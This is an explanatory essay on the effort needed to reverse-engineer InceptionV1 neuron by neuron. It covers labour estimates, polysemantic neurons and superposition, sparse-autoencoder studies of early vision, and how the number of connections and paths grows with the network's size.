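The arithmetic for a complete analysis is simple, but every figure in it except the number of neurons is an assumption. These are illustrations, with 40 working hours in a week and 48 working weeks in a year:

| Assumed effort | For 5,808 neurons | For 10,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Five minutes per neuron | 480 hours | 830 hours |
| One week per family of ten | 12 researcher-years | 21 researcher-years |
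| Three months per family of ten | 145 researcher-years | 250 researcher-years |
| Three months per neuron | 1,450 researcher-years | 2,500 researcher-years |

Five minutes is enough for the cursory look that many early-vision neurons got. At that rate, one person could get through all 10,000 in about five months. The group first expected the curve family to take a week. Three months is a cautious guess at the actual time, since the group says only "months" and more than one person worked on it. The last row drops the assumption that neurons come in families of ten. Families are common in early vision, but the group left open how far later features could be sorted this way.

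The labour required depends mostly on what counts as an explanation, and much less on the size of the network. Spending three months per family instead of five minutes per neuron multiplies the work by more than 500, while counting 10,000 neurons instead of 5,808 less than doubles it.

The total labour could be lower than these figures, because some of the work on the curve project went into developing techniques that later studies could reuse. It could also be higher, because curves were unusually convenient to study, and a neuron in mixed4d that detects some part of a dog would be harder. The table also leaves out the work of fitting the explanations together and checking that they predict what the network does with a photograph.

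Very few people were available to do this work. Olah's slides from 2020 list more than 300 members in the project's open chat channel, about 20 of them active, and about ten researchers working on circuits at several institutions. *Curve Circuits* reports that the channel had more than 600 members by January 2021, but people could join without analysing any neurons. Ten researchers working full time would need 25 years to spend three months on each of 1,000 families.

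### Fifty thousand weights

When Olah gave the interview in 2021, the largest circuit the group had carefully understood was the curve circuit, with about 50,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, nearly all of them weights). The layer figures from Szegedy and colleagues add up to about 6.8 million parameters for all of InceptionV1. The curve circuit is therefore equivalent to about 0.7 per cent of the network, or nearly 8 per cent of early vision. The comparison is rough because the 50,000 weights belong to the hand-written version of the circuit.

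The largest language models of the time had hundreds of billions of parameters. A model with 100 billion has two million times as many as 50,000, while InceptionV1 has 136 times as many. A team that could do 136 times as much work could finish InceptionV1, but the same amount of work would cover only a tiny fraction of the language model.

Olah called this the main downside of circuits but was still optimistic, partly because networks contain repeated structures. Some features are rotated copies of one another, a symmetry the group called equivariance, and using it had cut the work on curves about fiftyfold. Olah was encouraged that a single pattern could save more than an order of magnitude, since several such savings might make very large networks manageable.

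However, the figure of 50,000 already includes that saving. The group could explain so many weights because most were rotated copies, so the same factor of 50 cannot also narrow the gap between 50,000 and 100 billion. Even if every part of a language model with 100 billion parameters had as much symmetry, the equivalent of two billion distinct parameters would remain. Closing the gap would take other patterns with savings at least as large, and Olah did not have a second example on that scale.

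He also suggested that researchers might not need to examine everything so closely, just as a doctor treating a heart problem does not analyse the patient's foot. They could first map the network's large-scale structure, then study in detail only the parts that matter for safety, such as those involved in social reasoning, and ignore the parts that recognise fruit. This might save an enormous amount of labour, but it gives up the aim of explaining the whole network and depends on a map good enough to show which parts are safe to ignore.

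### A thousand auditors

Olah's most direct answer was to use more people. If neural networks came to matter enough, he said, putting 1,000 people to work on "systematically auditing things doesn't seem entirely crazy". Rob Wiblin, his interviewer, asked why not 10,000 or 100,000. Olah agreed, and pointed to the number of people who work on internet security.

A thousand people would be plenty to analyse InceptionV1. They could do 250 researcher-years of work in three months, and 2,500 in two and a half years. Being able to study exactly the same network also helps, which is partly why OpenAI built the Microscope. If one researcher explains the car detector by its inputs from the window and wheel detectors, anyone else can look up the three neurons and check.

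The work would not divide perfectly among people. Each explanation relies on those of earlier neurons, so people assigned to the later layers would have to wait or use provisional labels. New auditors would also need training. When a listener asked how to get better at understanding networks, Olah mostly recommended practice and spending a lot of time looking at them.

For language models, a thousand people would not be nearly enough. At three researcher-months per family of ten neurons, they would need 25 years for every million neurons, and large language models have millions. If the labour grows with the number of weights instead, a model with 100 billion weights would take about 3.7 million researcher-years. Even 100,000 researchers would need 37 years, and the model would be long out of use by the time they finished.

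Wiblin also asked about automating the analysis with other machine learning systems. Olah said this was "totally an option" and a good fallback, but not his favourite. His objection was partly aesthetic, since he liked the idea of humans understanding things. He was also nervous about the proposals he had heard, which combined ideas from AI alignment (research on making AI systems do what people intend) with ideas from circuits. Neither set of ideas was mature, so the combination could fail in many places.

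That second objection was reasonable in 2021 but would weaken as the methods improved. The aesthetic objection would not weaken, but anyone who insists that people do the understanding has to accept the figures above or find a much shorter explanation.

### How the work ended

Olah led OpenAI's interpretability team until December 2020, then left with some colleagues to help start Anthropic, an AI company that focuses on large models and safety. The last two articles in the Circuits thread appeared in the same week of April 2021.

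*Branch Specialization* (2021) and *Weight Banding* (2021) both moved away from single neurons. *Branch Specialization* compares most of the earlier work to the study of "tiny little veins" and looks for larger structures that might correspond to organs. *Weight Banding* describes a strikingly uniform pattern in the weights of the last layer of many image classifiers. The Circuits thread had by then produced nine articles in thirteen months. Only two families of neurons, 25 neurons in total, had articles of their own, and the planned third article on curves had not appeared.

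In July 2021, Distill (2021) announced that the journal would pause for a year, and perhaps indefinitely. Its volunteer editors were burnt out. Some of the early articles had each taken them more than 50 hours to improve, and they believed the main obstacle to more articles of this kind was the effort and unusual combination of skills required. At 50 hours each, articles on 1,000 families would have taken the editors alone 50,000 hours, or about 26 years of full-time work. Olah and Nick Cammarata helped draft the announcement, so some of the same people were dividing their time between the journal and the study of neurons.

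The pause did not force the thread to close, because Distill allowed existing threads to add articles. But the researchers who had started it had moved on from vision to language models by December 2021, when Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* took the first steps towards reverse engineering transformers, the type of network that language models use. InceptionV1 was seven years old, and there was a good case for moving to the systems that people were about to rely on, whether or not they had finished analysing the old network.

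### What more hours would have bought

A shortage of labour is enough to explain why most of InceptionV1 was never studied in as much depth as its curve detectors. Ten researchers could not have studied 1,000 families that closely in the time they had, and some of the central researchers left partway through. The whole network would have taken 250 researcher-years, or fifty people working for five years. That is a lot for a new field with no obvious customer, but a large company could have managed it.

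Lack of time is a much weaker explanation for the neurons that people had examined and still could not describe. One person can take a quick look at every neuron in a few months, and Olah said in the interview that the group had already done this for some vision models. If they had lacked only time, most neurons should have ended up with rough but correct descriptions that needed more detail. Many did, but people also found neurons like those in mixed3b that respond to a jumble of things, and others with several clear but unrelated meanings.

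In 2020, when the project still had its whole team, Olah and colleagues already called neurons with several meanings a major challenge. Gorton, who returned to InceptionV1 in 2024 with sparse autoencoders, describes them as a roadblock for the original project. A thousand auditors could list everything that makes such a neuron fire and still not know which of its meanings a neuron in a later layer was using.

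## Neurons that respond to several unrelated things

Neuron 55 in layer mixed4e (4e:55) fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and the legs of cats. Olah and colleagues call such a neuron polysemantic because it responds to several unrelated things. The same neuron had already raised doubts in 2017 about whether neurons are the right units of analysis.

A neuron can respond to several kinds of object and still have a single meaning. According to the appendix to *Feature Visualization*, many neurons in mixed4e respond to more than one concept, but the concepts usually look alike, such as satellite dishes and sombreros. One neuron in mixed5a responds to several kinds of ball. A short description covers everything that activates these neurons, so they are no harder to use in an explanation than a curve detector.

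The optimised images suggest that 4e:55 does not respond to a single property that cats and cars share. They contain cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. If the neuron responded to a shared property, the program that makes the images would have built up that property and would not have needed to add whiskers. The images are imperfect evidence because the program had to make them differ from one another, and *Feature Visualization* warns that this requirement can introduce unrelated details such as eyes. But a car front would be a much larger error than a stray eye, and photographs of cars also activate the neuron.

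The images for 4e:55 show different things, which suggests that the neuron does not detect a single property nobody has a word for. High-low frequency detectors also looked puzzling at first, but their images all showed the same contrast.

Polysemantic neurons are harder to analyze when they connect to each other. If two connected neurons each respond to five unrelated things, there are 25 possible connections between a thing the first responds to and a thing the second responds to, but only one set of weights.

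### A car detector that the network takes apart

Layer mixed4c has a clean car detector, which looks for windows above wheels. The next layer could most simply keep it, but Olah and colleagues found that it spreads the car feature over a number of neurons that mostly do something else, many of which detect dogs. This is evidence against the explanation that some neurons respond to both cats and cars because the network never managed to separate the two.

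So the network had already separated cars from dogs and then mixed them again. Olah and colleagues conclude that polysemantic neurons are in some sense deliberate. Nobody planned them, but training favours whatever reduces the network's errors, and sharing neurons could reduce errors by freeing other neurons for other tasks. The network has a few hundred neurons per layer and many things to distinguish, including the more than one hundred dog breeds in ImageNet. A later layer can still recover the dog feature as long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place.

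This is one circuit, and an accident of training could have produced it. The case that sharing neurons is useful is stronger if sharing them lets a network store more, which is a question about geometry.

### More directions than neurons

At any position in an image, the activity of a layer with n neurons is a list of n numbers, or a point in a space with n dimensions. A feature can correspond to any direction in that space. The direction lies along an axis if a single neuron represents the feature, and between axes if the feature is spread over several neurons.

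A later neuron can measure how strongly a feature is present by taking the dot product of the layer's activity and the feature's direction, which means multiplying them number by number and adding up the products. Two directions at right angles have a dot product of zero, so one feature has no effect on the measurement of the other. A layer with n neurons has room for at most n directions that are all at right angles to each other, so if every feature needs one of these, the layer can't store more than n features.

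However, if the angles only have to be close to 90 degrees, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with n. Most pairs of directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles. In the 528-dimensional space of mixed4d's neurons, two random directions are typically within about 2.5 degrees of a right angle. Because the angles are not exactly 90 degrees, each feature slightly disturbs the measurement of the others, which researchers call interference.

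Interference only matters when features are present, and most features are absent from most parts of an image. Few patches of a photograph contain a dog's head, and fewer contain both a dog's head and a car. Superposition works because there are many nearly perpendicular directions and because rare features seldom occur together.

### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built networks small enough to show this happening. The input x is a list of feature values. Each value is zero with probability S, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network has to compress x into a shorter list h and then recover the original:

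h = Wx

x′ = max(0, Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that represents feature i, and b is a list of biases. Training minimises Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

The researchers gave one such network five features to represent in only two dimensions. When the features were common, the network put the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five and arranged them like the corners of a pentagon.

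The reason is visible in the error for inputs that contain one feature at full strength:

Σ Iᵢ(1 − max(0, |Wᵢ|² + bᵢ))² + Σ Iⱼ max(0, Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

The left-hand sum runs over all features and is the cost of failing to represent them. The right-hand sum runs over all pairs of different features and is the cost of interference. With equal importance, no biases and directions of length 1, the totals are easy to work out. The last column leaves out the step that sets negative values to zero:

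| Arrangement | Features dropped | Error | Error without the zero step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two directions at right angles | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Two opposite pairs | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Pentagon | 0 | 0.95 | 7.5 |

Without a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, the interference from extra features outweighs the benefit of representing them, and the network does best with two. The ReLU removes interference between directions more than 90 degrees apart, because that interference is negative, and leaves only the weak positive interference between neighbours in the pentagon. InceptionV1 also applies a ReLU after every convolution.

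Suppose the features are labelled A to E, in order around the pentagon. If A is present at strength 1, the network's output is 1 for A but, because of interference, also 0.31 for its neighbours B and E. A negative bias can suppress these false outputs. It also lowers the output for A, which longer feature vectors can restore. Elhage and colleagues found both adjustments in trained networks.

When A and C are present together, their directions add up to a shorter arrow that points exactly along B. The network outputs 0.62 for B and only 0.19 each for A and C, even though B is absent. The two numbers in h are the same as for an input with B alone at strength 0.62, so no later calculation can distinguish the two inputs.

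How much this matters depends on how often features occur together. If each of five independent features is absent from 80 per cent of inputs, two or more are present in 26 per cent of inputs. If each is absent from 90 per cent, that figure falls to 8 per cent. The pentagon arrangement is therefore worthwhile only when features are rare.

The toy networks may also help explain the car circuit. When Elhage and colleagues included features that never occurred together, the networks tended to let those features interfere with one another. Where possible, they put features that always occurred together at right angles to each other. A network that follows the same pattern would tend to combine cars with dogs, which rarely appear together in photographs, and keep dogs' ears separate from dogs' noses.

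Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear which of these results carry over to real networks. The toy networks prove that ordinary training can produce superposition, but they do not prove that superposition is why neuron 4e:55 responds to several unrelated things.

### Why clean neurons exist, and why they could mislead

InceptionV1 still has some clean neurons, even though superposition is useful. Elhage and colleagues suggest that two pressures compete. The network sets negative values to zero separately for each neuron, which encourages features to line up with individual neurons, while superposition pushes them out of that alignment. In the toy networks, more important features keep their own directions for longer than less important ones.

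In his 2023 talk, Olah suggested that clean neurons represent particularly common and important features, while rarer or less important ones are in superposition. If so, the neurons that the group explained best, such as the curve detectors, were not a fair sample of what the network represents. The group's success with them is little evidence of how hard the other features would be to explain.

Olah was more worried about superposition than about size because he had ideas for handling large networks, but thought it hard even to start without access to the units that need explaining. He also wanted interpretability to support claims that a model will never deliberately do a certain thing. That requires ruling out any feature that would take part in doing it, and a feature that rarely fires could occupy a direction nobody has examined. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah likewise treats superposition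 as the foundational problem and scaling as a later one.

In 2020 the group hoped to "unfold" networks so that polysemantic neurons became pure features, but it had no good way to find the right directions. Random directions would not work. *Feature Visualization* reports that they often seem interpretable, but less often than neurons do.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

A sparse autoencoder looks for the directions automatically. It takes the activity x of a layer and calculates a longer list f of feature strengths, then uses the list to rebuild x:

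f = max(0, Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Each dᵢ is a direction in the layer, and the autoencoder learns all of them along with its other weights. Its training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activity. The second is a penalty on each active feature, proportional to its strength, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could rebuild x perfectly by copying the neurons. The penalty makes the solution with the lowest total loss use only a few directions at a time. If the network built its activity from a few features out of a large set, those directions should be close to the ones the network uses.

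The pentagon shows why this can work. Activity along A could come from A at strength 1 or from B and E at 1.62 each. Both reconstruct the activity exactly, but the penalty is 1λ for A alone and 3.24λ for B and E, so the autoencoder uses A. The method fails when A and C are both present at full strength. The autoencoder can represent their combined activity as A and C, with a penalty of 2λ, or as B at strength 0.62, with a penalty of 0.62λ. It uses B, which is the same error the network makes.

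Researchers have to choose λ and the length of the list, but they don't have to label photographs or say what the features should be.

### Gorton's return to early vision

In 2024, Gorton applied this method to the five layers of early vision in InceptionV1. She sampled activity from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph, favouring positions with strong activity because most of the rest are background, and trained each autoencoder on five billion samples. She also checked her copy of the network against the original and corrected small differences in one normalisation step. A widely available conversion had introduced these differences, which significantly changed the network's behaviour.

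Olah considers the early layers of vision models his best example of networks with very little superposition. Even there, Gorton found features that were not visible in single neurons. The group's survey had failed to categorise neuron 44 in conv2d1, the second layer. Gorton's autoencoder split it into detectors for changes in brightness in various directions, for colour contrast, and for complex striped patterns. It also split a neuron in mixed3b that prefers boundaries with fur on one side into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one, both facing the same way.

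The curve detectors allowed a stricter test, because earlier work had established how to measure them. Gorton tested her features on the same kinds of drawn curves that the group had used. Some features closely matched the known neurons. Others responded to curve orientations between those the neurons detected, so months of work on the neurons could not have revealed them.

Gorton examined a neuron in mixed3b that responds to curves in two very different directions. An autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each curve and one for both. She suspected that the combined feature was a failure of the autoencoder, so she trained two more with a higher λ. As λ rose, the combined feature's strongest response shrank and those of the single-curve features grew.

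This supports her suspicion, and the single curves make better sense as features. But the result also depends on λ, which the researcher sets. If the double feature had been something unfamiliar rather than two curves, it would have been much harder to decide which value of λ gave the right answer.

Gorton presents these as examples from an early report and does not try to show systematically that they are typical. She then made a preliminary exploration of mixed5b, the last layer, where *Feature Visualization* had described most of the neurons' images as nonsensical collages. According to Bozoukov, Gorton found interpretable features in the layer's polysemantic neurons and a circuit leading into the layer from mixed5a. Superposition therefore seems to have hidden understandable features at both ends of the network, though the evidence for mixed5b is thinner.

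Bozoukov covered the layers in between, mixed4a to mixed4e, with a variant that replaces the penalty λ with a fixed limit of 32 active features. One of the circuits starts in mixed4b with features for animals that face left or right. These feed a feature for animal faces in mixed4c, which feeds features in mixed4d for fluffy white dogs and dogs' legs. The optimised images for these layers were often too abstract to interpret on their own, so Bozoukov also relied on photographs.

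### The price in features

A layer has a fixed number of neurons, but a researcher chooses the size of an autoencoder. In the first version of her paper, Gorton made her lists 2, 4, 4, 8 and 8 times as long as the number of neurons they covered. Applied to whole layers, these factors give:

| Layer | Neurons | Factor | Candidate features |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | 2 | 128 |
| conv2d1 | 64 | 4 | 256 |
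| conv2d2 | 192 | 4 | 768 |
| mixed3a | 256 | 8 | 2,048 |
| mixed3b | 480 | 8 | 3,840 |
| Total | 1,056 | | 7,040 |

The total is an upper limit because Gorton mainly covered the neurons of one window size in mixed3a and mixed3b. She assumed that each feature would stay within the group of neurons whose window suited it best. Bozoukov reports that she also found significant superposition across these groups, which is a reason to train on the whole layer even though the resulting list is longer.

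At three months per family of ten, explaining 7,040 features would take 176 researcher-years, compared with 26 for the neurons. Applying Bozoukov's factor of 16 to all twelve layers of the network gives about 93,000 candidates, which would take about 2,300 researcher-years to explain. A clean feature should be quicker to explain than a polysemantic neuron, and some candidates need no explanation because they never fire. Bozoukov cites a language model's autoencoder that used only 12 million of its 34 million features. Even so, switching from neurons to features makes each unit explainable partly by greatly increasing the number of units to explain.

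### Whether these are the true units

The 7,040 entries are candidates because the autoencoder produces a list of the chosen length whether or not the network has that many features. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tested how well autoencoders can measure superposition on 100 toy networks whose weights show the right answer. The measurements worsened when λ was extreme and when the list was too short for all the features. They also worsened when the list was very long, because the autoencoder could then split one feature into several. A researcher would need to know roughly how many features InceptionV1 has to choose a good length, which the autoencoder was supposed to reveal.

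Some features may have no natural number of parts. A curve can face in any direction, so any set of detectors, whether ten or thirty, divides a continuous circle of directions into pieces. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) study such features, which vary continuously over several dimensions, in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. When they trained autoencoders on points around a circle, longer lists of features cut the circle into finer arcs, and the total error kept falling slightly as the lists grew to dozens of entries. By this reasoning, the "missing" curve detectors could be better samples of one continuous feature rather than separate features that earlier researchers overlooked.

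This also affects whether the list is complete. If all features were separate and simple, an autoencoder with N entries would do best to learn the N most common ones. Rare features would be left out, but a longer list would always add more. With continuous features, the autoencoder may do better to divide a common one more finely than to learn a rare one. Michaud and colleagues express this with two rates. The i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and the error on a continuous feature falls in proportion to n^−β when it has n entries. If β is smaller than α, the number of different features discovered grows as

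N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, both within the range considered, making the list ten times as long yields only about five times as many features. In one simulation with a single continuous feature, an autoencoder with 100 million entries found just 3 million features.

The researchers do not know whether real autoencoders behave this badly, but they have good reason to doubt it. When a continuous feature varied in strength as well as direction, which is more realistic, the autoencoders stopped benefiting from more entries after about two per dimension. On mixed3b, they trained an autoencoder with 7,680 entries and found that a meaningful fraction pointed in almost the same direction as another entry. These could be fine slices of a continuous feature or duplicates. The sparsity penalty does little to discourage duplicates, since it is the same for two copies at half strength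 as for one at full strength. Either way, the autoencoder found fewer distinct features than it has entries.

Results from other vision models are also mixed. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained an autoencoder on a late stage of a network that identifies types of aircraft. Some of the features were interpretable, but others were still polysemantic. The researcher hugofry posted an experiment on the forum LessWrong in which an autoencoder for the image-processing part of CLIP produced dog features that each responded most strongly to photographs of many breeds. The photographs alone can't show whether the autoencoder failed to separate the breeds or CLIP had not separated them at that layer.

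Experiments on the features can provide better evidence. In *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) pair each feature's example photographs with its direction, which a researcher can manipulate to see how it influences the model. If the output changes as expected from the photographs, the feature influences the model and doesn't just appear in its activity. But several ways of dividing a layer into features could pass this test. For example, splitting a curve detector into two narrower ones would probably give two features that both influence the output as expected.

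A deeper doubt is whether a network's activity is a sum of separate features at all. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, challenges a strong version of this view. Elhage and colleagues offer only working definitions of a feature. They prefer to define it as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to, which they admit is slightly circular. This definition makes the features of InceptionV1 depend on a larger network that nobody has built.

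### What a change of unit can remove

Polysemantic neurons do not always imply superposition. If one neuron fires for both cats and cars, and another fires only for cats, subtracting the second from the first gives a clean signal for cars. The two neurons represent both features without loss, and the first is ambiguous only when it is read alone. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* reserves "superposition" for cases where a network stores more than its neurons can hold without loss.

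Gorton's results show that part of the difficulty in InceptionV1 came from using neurons as the unit of analysis. She studied the same network as the group but looked at directions instead, which made three neurons easier to understand: the one that the survey could not categorise, the fur boundary neuron and the double-curve neuron. Changing the unit removed the limit, at least in these cases.

The network itself compresses the features, so if a layer represents several thousand of them with a few hundred neurons, a complete explanation has to cover every feature, whichever tool finds them. Choosing a different unit of analysis also cannot undo a collision like the one in the pentagon, where A and C together are indistinguishable from B. The later layers receive the same two numbers as the analyst, so they cannot separate the two cases either.

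Elhage and colleagues describe a network in superposition as a noisy simulation of a larger one. A list of features and connections that left out interference would describe the larger network. It would predict InceptionV1's behavior well on most photographs but fail where features interfere with one another. A complete explanation would have to include this interference, because it affects what the network does.

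Researchers could instead try to train networks that mix their features less, as Olah and colleagues suggested in 2020, but these networks may be less accurate. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* found that dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, reduced both the effective number of features and the accuracy. Someone who needs to understand a network might accept lower accuracy, but studying the new network would not explain how InceptionV1 works.

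## How the number of connections grows

A list of neurons or features is only part of the explanation the group wanted. The group understood the car detector in mixed4c through the weights that link it to window and wheel detectors, and every other neuron has its own weights to explain. A network has far more connections than neurons, and as it gets bigger, the number of connections grows faster than the number of neurons.

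### Neurons, pairs and paths

The first five layers have 1,056 neurons. To count their connections, it is simplest to treat each narrow layer and the larger window after it as a single step, as the group did in its diagrams. Every neuron then connects to every neuron in the layer before, so the number of connected pairs is the product of the two layers' sizes:

| Step | Calculation | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
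| conv2d0 to conv2d1 | 64 × 64 | 4,096 |
| conv2d1 to conv2d2 | 64 × 192 | 12,288 |
| conv2d2 to mixed3a | 192 × 256 | 49,152 |
| mixed3a to mixed3b | 256 × 480 | 122,880 |
| Total | | 188,416 |

That is about 178 pairs per neuron, and each pair has a grid of up to 25 weights. Nearly two thirds of the pairs lie between the last two layers, because those are the widest.

A path runs through one neuron in each layer. From the first layer to the fifth there are 64 × 64 × 192 × 256 × 480 paths, or about 97 billion. One edge detector in the first layer can influence one curve detector in mixed3b along 3,145,728 of these paths.

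For a network with L layers of n neurons each, the three counts are:

neurons = nL

pairs = n²(L − 1)

paths = nᴸ

Doubling the width of a network doubles the number of neurons and quadruples the number of pairs of neurons in adjacent layers. In a network with n neurons per layer, adding a layer adds n² pairs but multiplies the number of paths by n, so the number of paths grows exponentially with depth. Together, the twelve layers of InceptionV1 have 5,808 neurons, about 3.2 million pairs and roughly 5 × 10³⁰ paths.

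Researchers don't have to trace each path separately if they can chain explanations. Once someone has explained the window detector, they can use "window" in the explanation of the car detector and ignore the edges and colours underneath. The work then grows with the number of pairs of neurons. Chaining only works if the label captures everything about the earlier neuron that matters to the later one. If the window detector also fires for picture frames, the error carries over into the explanation of the car detector, and someone has to trace back along a longer path to find it.

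The number of possible circuits is larger still. A circuit can include or leave out each neuron, so the 1,056 neurons of early vision have 2¹⁰⁵⁶ subsets, or about 10³¹⁸. If a circuit can also include or leave out each connection, there are 2¹⁸⁸⁴¹⁶ possibilities, a number with 56,719 digits. Researchers started from an interesting neuron and followed its largest weights instead of going through every possibility. But saying that a particular circuit is the right one, or the smallest one, still means making a claim about all the others.

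The count of pairs overstates the number of independent weights. In the 5×5 branch of mixed3b, the network first combines 256 inputs into 32 channels and then applies 96 filters to those channels. Multiplying the two steps together gives 614,400 weights, but the network stores only 84,992 numbers, so most of the weights in the product are not independent. Olah and colleagues describe the product as a low-rank matrix for this reason. To work with the smaller set of numbers, however, a researcher would have to figure out what the 32 channels mean, and they multiplied the steps together partly to avoid that.

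### Connections between mixed meanings

All these counts assume that a connection has one meaning. Olah and colleagues point out that if two connected neurons have five meanings each, there are effectively 25 connections between them, which cannot be considered separately. If the grid of weights between the neurons is strongly positive, the network might use only one of the 25 combinations, while other neurons cancel the side effects of the other 24. The grid would look the same whichever combination the network used. A path of five such neurons has 5⁵, or 3,125, combinations of meanings.

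Sparse autoencoders deal with this by giving each meaning its own direction. If the directions n₁ and n₂ represent two features and W is the matrix of weights between their layers, the connection between the features is n₁Wn₂ᵀ. Each of the 25 connections now has its own value, but there are many more connections to read. Gorton used eight features per neuron in both mixed3a and mixed3b, which multiplies the number of pairs between the two layers by 64, from 122,880 to 7,864,320. With the smaller factors she used in the first three layers, early vision as a whole has about 9.7 million pairs of features and 198 trillion paths. Replacing neurons with features multiplies the number of units by less than seven, but the number of pairs by 51 and the number of paths by 2,048.

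These are again upper limits. The new connections also cannot vary freely, because all 7.9 million come from the same 122,880 grids. When two features in a layer point in slightly similar directions, each one's connections include a faint copy of the other's. A full table of feature connections contains many weak entries that reflect only this overlap, and a reader has to tell them apart from weak connections that the network uses.

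Explaining how the network classifies a single photograph is much easier. With Bozoukov's limit of 32 active features, at most 1,024 pairs of features can be active at once between a position in one layer and the same position in the next. Someone who wants to know why the network classified a photograph as a minivan can ignore nearly everything else. But each photograph activates a different set of pairs, and an explanation of the whole network has to cover all of them.

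### The fifty strongest connections

The group coped with the number of connections by focusing on the strongest ones. Its online diagrams of early vision showed each neuron with the 50 neurons it connects to most strongly in the layer before and the 50 in the layer after. The group measured a connection's strength as the square root of the sum of the squared weights in the connection's grid, so that strong inhibition counts as much as strong excitation. It showed this many connections partly to guard against cherry-picking, since readers could see ones that the article did not discuss.

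A list of 50 inputs covers most of a neuron's inputs in a small layer such as conv2d1, where each neuron has only 64. A neuron in mixed3b has 256, so its list leaves out 206 of them. Between mixed3a and mixed3b, the lists of inputs and outputs together can show at most 36,800 pairs of neurons, which leaves out at least 86,080. Layers beyond early vision are wider, and a neuron in mixed5b has 832 inputs.

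Olah and colleagues call the rest a long tail of smaller connections. For the curve detectors, they thought the large weights mattered most, and the hand-written version suggests that they were right about the geometry. Whether a tail matters depends on how the effects of its connections add up. Suppose that each of the 206 omitted inputs to a neuron in mixed3b has 2 per cent of the effect of a strong input. If they raise and lower the neuron's activation at random, their combined effect is typically √206 × 2 per cent, or about 29 per cent of one strong input. If an image makes them all act in the same direction, they have the effect of more than four strong inputs.

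Superposition makes it more likely that the tail contains important connections. If a single neuron represents a feature, its connection to a later neuron appears as one large weight. If the network spreads the same feature evenly over 100 neurons, each of them needs a weight only a tenth as large to have the same total effect. A list of connections sorted by strength would probably put none of the hundred near the top. Such a list could miss the car feature that the network spreads over dog detectors in mixed4d.

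### What a neuron mainly does and what it never does

The claim "this neuron mainly detects curves" is about typical images, so a few odd responses would not make it false. On most typical images the small weights more or less cancel, so an explanation based on only the large weights is a reasonable approximation for this kind of claim. A researcher can check how good the approximation is by comparing its predictions with the neuron's real activity on a sample of photographs.

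A sample is much weaker evidence that a neuron, or a whole network, never does something. One exception refutes such a claim, and it may be an image that makes the effects of many small weights add up in a way that no sampled photograph did. To support the claim, researchers have to put a limit on the combined effect of all the omitted weights. This can be fairly easy for a single neuron, because the largest possible effect follows from the sizes of the weights and the largest values its inputs can take. Over several layers, the limits multiply and soon become too loose to exclude anything, so researchers would have to understand what the omitted weights do instead.

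Olah hoped that interpretability could eventually support claims of this kind about safety, so the tail matters more to the project's purpose than to its individual articles. Researchers call a circuit complete if it includes everything the network uses for a behaviour, but completeness has proved hard to test. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* examines formal tests that Wang and colleagues proposed for faithfulness, completeness and minimality. It found that removing components from a circuit that fails the completeness test can make it pass, and that a circuit can pass all three tests while containing a smaller circuit that also passes them. So even researchers who try to account for the tail may have no reliable way to tell when they have included enough of it.

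### Rotated copies

The number of connections would matter less if many of them were copies. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, compare this to reverse engineering a program and finding the same function pasted in many places, which a reader needs to understand only once. In InceptionV1 the copies are transformed versions of one feature, and the weights that connect them are transformed in the same way. In symbols, if T turns each neuron into its rotated counterpart, then

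W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))

with the grid of weights itself rotated to match.

In the simplest case, the inputs do not depend on direction. The fifteen high-low frequency detectors share the same two groups of inputs, and only the pattern of weights rotates with the detector's direction, so one template describes all fifteen. The same pattern occurs with inputs and outputs swapped when colour contrast detectors, which respond to green on one side and purple on the other, combine into a neuron that responds to green surrounded by purple in any direction.

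When both layers contain rotated copies, the angle between two neurons determines which template describes their weights. Four early curve detectors and four later ones, each set spaced 90 degrees apart, have 16 grids of weights between them but only four relative angles, so four templates cover them all. With ten copies in each layer, ten templates cover 100 grids.

The reduction can be larger when a family of detectors varies in two ways. In InceptionV1, a horizontal line detector responds to a change of colour across the line, whatever the colours are. If 50 colour contrast detectors, covering ten angles and five hues, were connected to ten line detectors, there would be 500 grids. Because the hue doesn't matter, ten templates would be enough, a fiftyfold reduction. This invented example shows how the reduction in the curve circuit could be that large.

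Symmetry gives the largest reduction anyone found in the network, but it only divides the number of paths by a constant and doesn't change how fast that number grows as layers are added. With ten rotated copies in each of five layers, there are 100,000 paths through the family. Rotating every layer together turns each path into nine equivalent ones, so only 10,000 are distinct. A sixth layer would multiply both numbers by ten.

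Copies also become rarer deeper in the network. According to Olah and colleagues, the great majority of features in early vision seem to have versions that differ in rotation, hue, scale or a combination of these. Colour variants persist until the seventh or eighth layer. In the middle layers, rotated versions become less prominent, and mirror-image pairs such as left-facing and right-facing dog snouts become common. This makes sense because photographs contain edges at every angle but few upside-down dogs. Mirror-image pairs reduce the work by half at most, which is not much help where the layers are widest.

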